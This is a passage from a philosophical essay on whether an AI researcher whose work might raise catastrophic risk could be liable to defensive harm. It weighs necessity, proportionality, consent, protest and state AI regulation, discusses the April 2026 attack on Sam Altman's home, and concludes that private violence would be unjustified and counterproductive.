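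Lazar's *Risky Killing* implies that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse the weaker the killer's evidence was. Lazar imagines a demolition worker who kills a man on top of a building because she takes him for a sniper. In one version, she has heard on the radio where the shots are coming from and has checked with a telescope, so she is 99 per cent sure. In the other, she can see him only dimly and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper. The man is innocent in both versions, so she violates his right to life either way.

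Lazar thinks the second killing is a graver wrong than the first, whereas a more natural view is that the two are equally wrong given the facts and she is only more to blame for the second. On his account, the second killing shows that she was ready to kill the man even if he was very probably innocent, which disrespects him more and makes his safety depend more on luck. If Lazar is right, someone who kills an innocent researcher on 55 per cent confidence has a weaker excuse than someone who was nearly certain, and also does her a greater wrong.

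### What expert disagreement does to the justification

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, report that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, although experts generally agree that it isn't zero. This agreement helps the critic show that AI is dangerous, but not that the researcher is, because experts who agree about the overall danger can still disagree about whether her method adds to it. For example, a method that makes systems easier to control might also make them more useful, and so lead firms to build powerful ones sooner.

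Disagreement about that question could easily reverse the critic's conclusion. In the example, each percentage point of confidence changes the expected net number of deaths by 160. If informed people are divided about whether work like hers helps, someone with no special evidence has little reason to trust his own estimate of 55 per cent over another person's estimate of 45 per cent.

On a fact-relative view, the disagreement doesn't affect whether she has lost her right, but it makes it harder for anyone to know whether she has. It also makes it harder to call her careless, since she can point to competent people who share her opinion.

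The danger to her grows with the number of people judging her. If thousands of people separately estimate how dangerous she is, some will badly overestimate it, and they are the ones most likely to act. Bolinger's shared rules are meant to solve this problem. ACLS's *Rewriting Rights*, a summary of Bolinger's later book, takes the same approach. On this view, it would be unjust to assess mistaken defenders one at a time, because what people owe one another depends on which rules would best coordinate everyone trying to avoid making mistakes or being harmed by them.

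Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives states a legal duty to regulate AI. The principle says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious and irreversible harm. But it doesn't easily justify attacking someone. A state can regulate every AI firm without deciding that any particular researcher has lost her rights, but an attacker who appeals to her liability has to decide that she has. If he is wrong and kills her, he causes the kind of harm the principle is meant to prevent.

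### Harm to people who don't exist yet

The figure of 8,000 includes only people who are alive now. If we also count a trillion future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, the expected loss rises to about a million lives. Nothing about the researcher or her work has changed, which is another reason to doubt that the expected loss measures her liability.

Future people raise a further problem if a person is liable only when she threatens to wrong someone, a condition that Bowen and Goodrich call the Wrong Restriction. In their favourite counterexample, Alma must choose between conserving resources and depleting them. If she depletes them, life will be slightly better for the next century but much worse several centuries later, though still worth living. Her choice also affects who is born, so the people living in that later period would never have existed if she had conserved,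 and depletion makes none of them worse off.

Bowen and Goodrich assume that it would still be impermissible for Alma to deplete the resources. If she chooses to do so, they think she is liable to some harm that would prevent it, even though she wrongs nobody. It seems we wouldn't owe her compensation for that harm. On their alternative, the action must be impermissible all things considered, but it needn't wrong anyone. Some philosophers would deny that Alma does anything impermissible, and Bowen and Goodrich admit they have little to say in reply. But they think other cases support their proposal too, such as that of a woman who chooses to cause the extinction of humanity.

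A critic who fears that AI will kill everyone doesn't need this proposal, because killing everyone would wrong people alive now. The proposal matters more for AI systems whose worst effects would come later. Suppose a system left humanity stuck for centuries in a society that was bad but bearable. Such large effects would also change who was born, so the people living in that society might owe their existence to the system. The researcher couldn't be liable for threatening to bring about their situation if the Wrong Restriction is true, but she could be if Bowen and Goodrich are right.

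However, they offer only a necessary condition for liability, so someone can act impermissibly and still not be liable. They also judge permissibility by the facts, so a critic would have to show that the researcher's work really is impermissible. Showing that it might turn out badly isn't enough. If the work is in fact permissible, perhaps because it makes AI safer on the whole, she isn't liable.

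Alma is also culpable, and Bowen and Goodrich mention this when they argue that harming her wouldn't wrong her. She would be much less obviously liable if she had depleted the resources while reasonably believing she was conserving them, and the hypothetical researcher is more like this second Alma.

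## What resistance would still have to satisfy

Even if a critic established that the hypothetical researcher is liable to defensive harm, it wouldn't follow that anyone may harm her. Her liability would mean that a harm that averted the threat wouldn't wrong her, but it wouldn't be a reason to inflict that harm. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, points out that the case for killing an attacker has two parts. The attacker's liability removes the usual objection to killing him, and the good of saving the victim provides the reason to do it. The second part is easy to forget because it is so obvious in most examples. Liable people's lives still matter, which is why someone who could escape a gang by killing one member may not kill them all.

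In the researcher's case the second part isn't obvious at all, because harming her might not save anybody.

### Comparing the alternatives

Necessity depends on who would be harmed as well as how much, so it isn't quite right to describe it, as people often do, as a duty to use the least harmful method that works. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a victim who can stop a culpable attacker either by breaking his arm or in a way that leaves him unhurt but breaks an innocent person's finger. A broken finger is the smaller harm, yet she should plainly break the attacker's arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one influential solution is to give harm to liable people less weight than harm to everyone else.

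Presumably the discount should be smaller for people who aren't to blame. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that if a defender and a non-culpable threat can both survive by sharing the burden or risk, the defender must take an equal share. The more culpable the threat is, the less the defender has to take on. If Ford is right, people who feared the researcher's work would have to accept considerable burdens before harming her, including slow and often disappointing campaigns for a law.

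Defenders must also consider how likely each option is to work. If killing Attacker would give Victim a 90 per cent chance of survival and breaking his arm only 10 per cent, killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm would give Victim a 70 per cent chance, killing him may not be. A critic who likens lawful campaigns against AI to the 10 per cent option still has to compare them with what an attack would achieve. If a campaign had a 2 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and an attack on the researcher had none, the attack would be unnecessary.

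A less harmful option counts only if it is available to the defender. Victim needn't use a harmless karate chop if he doesn't know karate, or escape through a trapdoor he has no reason to think is there. Most critics of AI, however, have reason to think they can appeal to legislatures.

Whether defensive harm is necessary also depends on what other people can do. Eggert (2024), in *Necessity and other-defence*, argues that when several people pursue the same defensive aim, necessity requires them to minimise harm across the whole group. It would follow that if a regulator can stop a dangerous release with an order, a private citizen can't justify violence on the grounds that he can't issue one himself.

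Kieran Oberman and others would widen the comparison further. Suppose two runaway trolleys are each about to kill five people, and you have time to divert only one. You can send the first onto a track where it will kill Workman, or the second onto an empty track. Killing Workman is the only way to save the first five, but it seems wrong, because you could save just as many people without killing anyone. Someone who wants to protect people from AI should therefore ask whether he could do as much good without harming anyone, even by protecting different people from a different danger.

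Steinhoff doubts that the ordinary rules of self-defence apply to people like the researcher, who is working at her desk and isn't about to attack anyone. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, he reserves the term "self-defence" for force against people who are attacking or about to attack. He thinks force against other "threatening" people needs a separate justification, with different criteria.

### Force that is unnecessary or futile

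In a case called Jump, Gunman chases Victim to the edge of a cliff. Victim has a parachute and could jump to safety at little risk, but he shoots Gunman instead. He shouldn't have, but philosophers disagree about whether he wrongs Gunman. Internalists, including McMahan, think people can be liable only to necessary harm, so Gunman isn't liable to be shot. This seems to imply, awkwardly, that Gunman is permitted to shoot back even though he started the attack. Externalists think Gunman's liability depends only on what he has done, so the shot doesn't wrong him.

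Frowe takes a position in between, arguing that a harm is defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. On her view, Gunman is liable because shooting him would stop him. But a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose isn't liable to defensive harm, because harming her would not save him.

This dispute is mostly about culpable aggressors. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, holds that they lose some of their rights against unnecessary force, while innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalism is likewise especially worrying in the case of the homeowner who mistakes a harmless visitor for a murderer. If the visitor could save himself by stepping aside but kills the homeowner instead, the homeowner seems to have a real complaint. The researcher would seem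 to have the same complaint if people used unnecessary force on her. Even on Frowe's view, she wouldn't be liable to a harm that came too late to make a difference, for instance because the firm already had her method and no longer needed her.

Some critics may think that a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. Philosophers have written about hopeless resistance. In one example, a gang has surrounded Wayne, who has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them before the rest kill him. Shooting won't save him, so it seems to fail the necessity test, but many people find it absurd to tell him to hold his fire. Some philosophers reply that he would be defending his honour, and others that he would be protesting against the wrong.

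An attack on the researcher would be hard to describe in the same way. Wayne would be shooting at people who are trying to murder him, whereas the researcher is trying to keep people safe. People can also protest against her work without hurting her.

### Options that the defender gave up earlier

Suppose Villain is trying to kill Victim, who has a Taser and a gun. Victim destroys the Taser and can now save himself only by shooting Villain dead. Killing is now his least harmful option, but only because he destroyed a less harmful one.

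Schwartz (2020), in *Necessity Historically Considered*, argues that necessity applies to such earlier choices too. Once you have good reason to think that an attack is coming, you should choose the least harmful way of stopping it. If you fail to acquire or keep that option, you may later be unable to meet the requirement. This is less plausible if keeping the option would have required a large sacrifice from you.

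Jonas Haeg replied in 2025 that it depends on who is attacking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, a defender's earlier choices count against him only when his attacker isn't culpable. Victim could then shoot a murderer as if he had never owned a Taser. He would need a stronger justification for shooting the drugged boy, though Haeg doesn't think that would always be wrong in these circumstances.

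By extension, anyone who wanted to use force against a blameless researcher would have to account for what they did beforehand. Warnings about AI have been public for years. Someone who believed them, took no part in any lawful effort to reduce the danger and then turned to force because time had run out would be like Victim without his Taser. This objection is weaker against someone who campaigned for a decade and lost, though losing wouldn't make violence any more likely to work.

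### How much harm, and to how many people

Even necessary force has to be proportionate. McMahan and Bazargan think that narrow proportionality, which limits how much harm a defender may do to liable people, depends partly on fault. If they are right, a researcher who isn't to blame is liable to less harm than a culpable person who poses the same threat.

Quong disagrees. He compares Dave, who sets out to mug somebody violently and has no excuse, with Eric, who plans the same crime under some mild coercion. Quong finds it hard to believe that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's. He thinks the limit depends on how important the threatened right is. But Eric is still largely to blame, so the example shows at most that small differences in culpability don't matter. It is weak evidence about people who aren't culpable at all. Quong's view is also less bad for the researcher than it sounds,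 because he doesn't think people like the careful driver are liable in the first place.

Proportionality is also harder to judge when many people each bear a little responsibility. If a gang is trying to murder you, it seems proportionate to kill several of them, and perhaps all of them. Kamm suggests comparing the wrong you face with what you would have to do to each attacker separately. If every comparison comes out acceptable, so does the whole defence. But then there is no upper limit on how many attackers you may kill, which is hard to accept when they are barely responsible. Large AI systems depend on the work of thousands of people, and this test would not limit how many of them could be harmed.

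Philosophers have proposed several ways of setting a limit. Some think that so many deaths can together be bad enough to outweigh the justification for each. Kerah Gordon-Solmon denies that every one of the attackers is liable. On Bazargan's view, a lesser-evil justification can cover the harm to which a person isn't liable, and this also produces a limit. Suppose 100 people are each 5 per cent responsible for a threat to one person's life. If death is 100 units of harm and each of them keeps a right against 95, killing them all would infringe rights against 9,500 units to save the victim from 100.

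Proportionality compares the harm an attacker does with the harm he prevents, so the limit on defensive harm would be far higher if the threat were a catastrophe that would kill everyone. But an attack that wouldn't reduce the danger has no benefit to weigh, however many lives are at stake. If an attack would increase the danger, the size of the catastrophe makes it worse.

An attack could also lead to the deaths of people the researcher would have saved. In one example, Valerie is about to rescue Billy when Amanda attacks her. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but it will stop her from reaching Billy in time. It seems Valerie may use more force to defend herself than she could if only her finger were at stake. If the researcher's method makes AI safer, her position is like Valerie's.

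Any harm to her family or people passing by would have to meet the stricter standard of wide proportionality.

### Defending people who would rather not be defended

A critic who attacked the researcher on humanity's behalf would be defending billions of people who hadn't asked him to. Many philosophers think it is wrong to defend a competent adult who refuses to be defended. Parry imagines someone sawing through the cable of an elevator to kill the man inside. You could shoot the attacker, but the passenger is a committed pacifist and tells you not to. Parry thinks you shouldn't shoot. The reason for killing the attacker was to benefit the passenger, and Parry thinks people can stop others from using their good as a justification.

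Consent is harder to apply to groups, because their members disagree. If five people are in the elevator and four of them refuse to be defended, you may surely still shoot to save the fifth. McMahan and Frowe conclude that consent hardly matters for groups, because one person who doesn't refuse is enough. The critic would always meet this minimal requirement, because he is a potential victim himself and certainly consents.

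Parry defends a stricter rule, the Proportionate Consent Requirement. Under this rule, only the benefits to people who don't validly refuse a rescue count, and those benefits must be enough to justify all the harm the rescue will do. Suppose you can save the five only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. If four of them validly refuse, only the benefit to the fifth counts, and saving one life isn't enough to justify killing an innocent person.

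One might object that a passenger has no right to refuse rescue if refusing will doom the others. Parry replies that nobody has a reason to create a justification for killing an innocent person. If four people were tied to a trolley track and a rescuer would divert the trolley onto a bystander only if doing so would save five, it would be bizarre to step onto the track to become the fifth. That is true, but the reply is weaker for the elevator, because a passenger who refuses rescue is going to die, whereas someone who stays off the track is safe. Counting the passenger's life wouldn't put anyone new in danger.

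How much the rule would restrict the critic depends on how certain the catastrophe is. If it were certain to kill all 8 billion people and force would prevent it, he could still count 8 million lives even if all but one person in a thousand refused. But the critic in the earlier example, who was 55 per cent confident, expects to save a net 800 lives on average. He could count only 200 of those if three quarters of the world refused, and only 0.8 if all but one person in a thousand did.

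Nobody knows how many people would refuse. Many want AI built, but someone who wants better medicines can also want protection from a catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that polls show most people in the United States are pessimistic about AI's future impact, generally because of more immediate concerns such as automation at work. Someone can be pessimistic about AI without wanting a stranger to use violence for their sake. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, argues that we need some way of combining people's consent and refusal because people can disagree about how much risk to accept and whether an intervention would be better than leaving things alone. People disagree about both in the case of AI.

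### Whether the researcher may fight back

On most accounts, a researcher who isn't liable may defend herself against an attacker who has no other justification. Even if she were liable to some necessary harm, she could probably still defend herself against an unnecessary attack, because it would go beyond her liability. Her defence would also have to be necessary and proportionate, so if she could safely leave and call the police, she should. She may not use force against people who are only criticising her or picketing her office, because they aren't threatening her with unjust harm.

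It is harder to say what she may do if her attacker really has a lesser-evil justification. Suppose Engineer is about to divert a trolley from five people onto Workman, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Engineer and destroy the switch. Steinhoff thinks Engineer is liable despite being justified, and that Workman may throw the grenade. McMahan thinks Workman may not kill Engineer, but may jam the switch if he can do so without harming Engineer. Frowe thinks he may not do even that, because she thinks Engineer is required to save the five and morality can't also permit Workman to prevent it.

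Frowe's view would be very demanding if it applied to the researcher, who might not even be allowed to lock her door against someone whose attack would save enough lives. But it would apply only if the attack really would save them, and she would have little reason to believe an attacker who said it would.

### Protest and civil disobedience

People who criticize a researcher, resign, protest lawfully or call for regulation do not have to show that she is liable to defensive harm. They can still wrong her, for example by lying about her or threatening her.

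The line between pressure and harm isn't always clear. A commenter on the essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* wonders whether a hunger strike is almost violent, because a death would make the people who build AI feel guilty. Another commenter replies that critics already accuse those people of threatening everyone's life. The reply seems correct about rights. A researcher has no right to be spared guilt, although that doesn't make a hunger strike wise.

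Parry's account of consent suggests that protesters can make an action harder to justify by refusing its benefits. He discusses the British marchers who chanted "Not in My Name!" before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the government had argued would protect them. Parry thinks that by refusing this protection, they prevented the government from counting it among the war's benefits, and so made the war harder to justify even if nobody listened. Similarly, a firm that defends a risky AI project by its benefits to humanity may not be able to count the benefits to people who have refused them. Protesters could weaken the case for the project in this way without claiming that anyone who works on it has lost a right.

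Civil disobedience needs more justification, because it breaks the law and often burdens other people. Protesters who block a laboratory's entrance keep its staff from working and may delay people who have nothing to do with it. Rawls thought that civil disobedience was normally justified only against substantial and clear injustice, after sincere legal appeals had failed, and when it wouldn't lead to a general breakdown of respect for law. The first condition is the hardest for AI protesters to meet, since experts disagree about how dangerous the work is. The protesters might reply that the injustice lies in exposing people to a serious risk without asking them, and that this could be clear even if the size of the risk isn't.

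Protest can be justified even if the researcher is not liable, provided that it remains non-violent and does her little harm. Destroying property is much harder to justify, because fires spread and people who set out to damage a building may injure someone inside it.

### What the law can do

A law can prevent work that an attack on one researcher can't, because it can bind every researcher and firm at once. If she stops work, her firm can hire somebody else, and if the firm stops, a competitor can continue. Officials can also hear her evidence before they act, and a court can correct their mistakes. These are further reasons to treat a ban enforced by police and courts differently from private force, although state enforcement still has to be necessary and proportionate, and a government can pass a bad law.

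Several US states have begun to regulate the most powerful AI systems. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

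These laws mostly require firms to disclose and report what they are doing, which is far less than a ban, so a critic could reasonably think them too weak. But people who want stricter rules can build on them, and the protection for whistleblowers makes it easier for researchers to report dangers. If the hypothetical researcher discovered that her method was dangerous, she would be among those best placed to warn the public, so her critics would have a good reason to want her to trust them.

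### Why private violence fails

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks on AI developers would increase the danger. Thousands of researchers work on AI in many countries with enormous funding, so harming individuals would probably just move talent and investment to more secure places. Frightened executives might rush to finish their systems. Firms could use the threat to justify keeping their research secret and cancelling outside audits, and their staff might start to see colleagues with safety concerns as a security risk. Governments might refuse to meet anyone from a movement associated with violence. International cooperation, which the essay regards as perhaps the only way to be safe, would become harder.

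These are predictions, and the essay has no data to support them. One commenter doubts that the damage would spread so far, since a violent group would probably be separate from the mainstream movement, as radical environmentalists have been. Another points out that supporters of violence are unlikely to argue their side, so mistakes in the essay may go uncorrected. But the case against violence doesn't depend on every prediction coming true. Anyone who wants to use force has to show that it would reduce the danger, which is very hard because researchers are so easy to replace. If even a few of the other predictions are right, an attack would leave everyone less safe.

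An attack on the researcher would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality even if she were liable. It would be unnecessary because peaceful alternatives are more likely to work, and disproportionate because it would do serious harm for little or no benefit.

### The attacks of April 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas that morning. According to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), nobody was injured, and local prosecutors were charging the man with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences. In a separate complaint, the US Department of Justice (2026) accuses him of possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property with explosives.

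His lawyers said he had been having an acute mental health crisis, and one of them called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The state case had not reached trial by 8 July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

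Four days before that attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. People object to data centres for many reasons, so the note doesn't show that whoever left it feared an AI catastrophe. But in the San Francisco case, investigators reported finding online writings in which the accused man warned of human extinction.

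After the San Francisco attack, the city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Other critics go further and say anyone who really believed AI would kill everybody would be attacking AI companies, so warnings of extinction are in effect calls for violence. Campaigners worried about AI risk condemned the attack and reject this argument. They say they have consistently opposed violence, that it would set back their cause, and that asking a government to stop dangerous work is quite different from attacking the people who do it.

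The campaigners are right that believing AI could kill everyone does not commit someone to supporting violence. That belief is only about the size of the danger. To justify violence, one would also have to believe that it would reduce the danger, that nothing less harmful would work as well, and that the victims had lost their right not to be harmed or that harming them was the lesser evil. Someone who is terrified of AI can consistently reject all of these claims.

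Someone who warns about the dangers of AI can oppose violence and still frighten an unstable listener into it. The listener's own choice comes between the warning and the attack, just as other people's choices come between the researcher's method and a catastrophe. A critic who holds the researcher responsible for what strangers do with her work should therefore also consider what strangers might do in response to his warnings. He can keep warning people if he thinks the danger is real, but he has reason to tell them plainly that violence would be wrong and wouldn't help.
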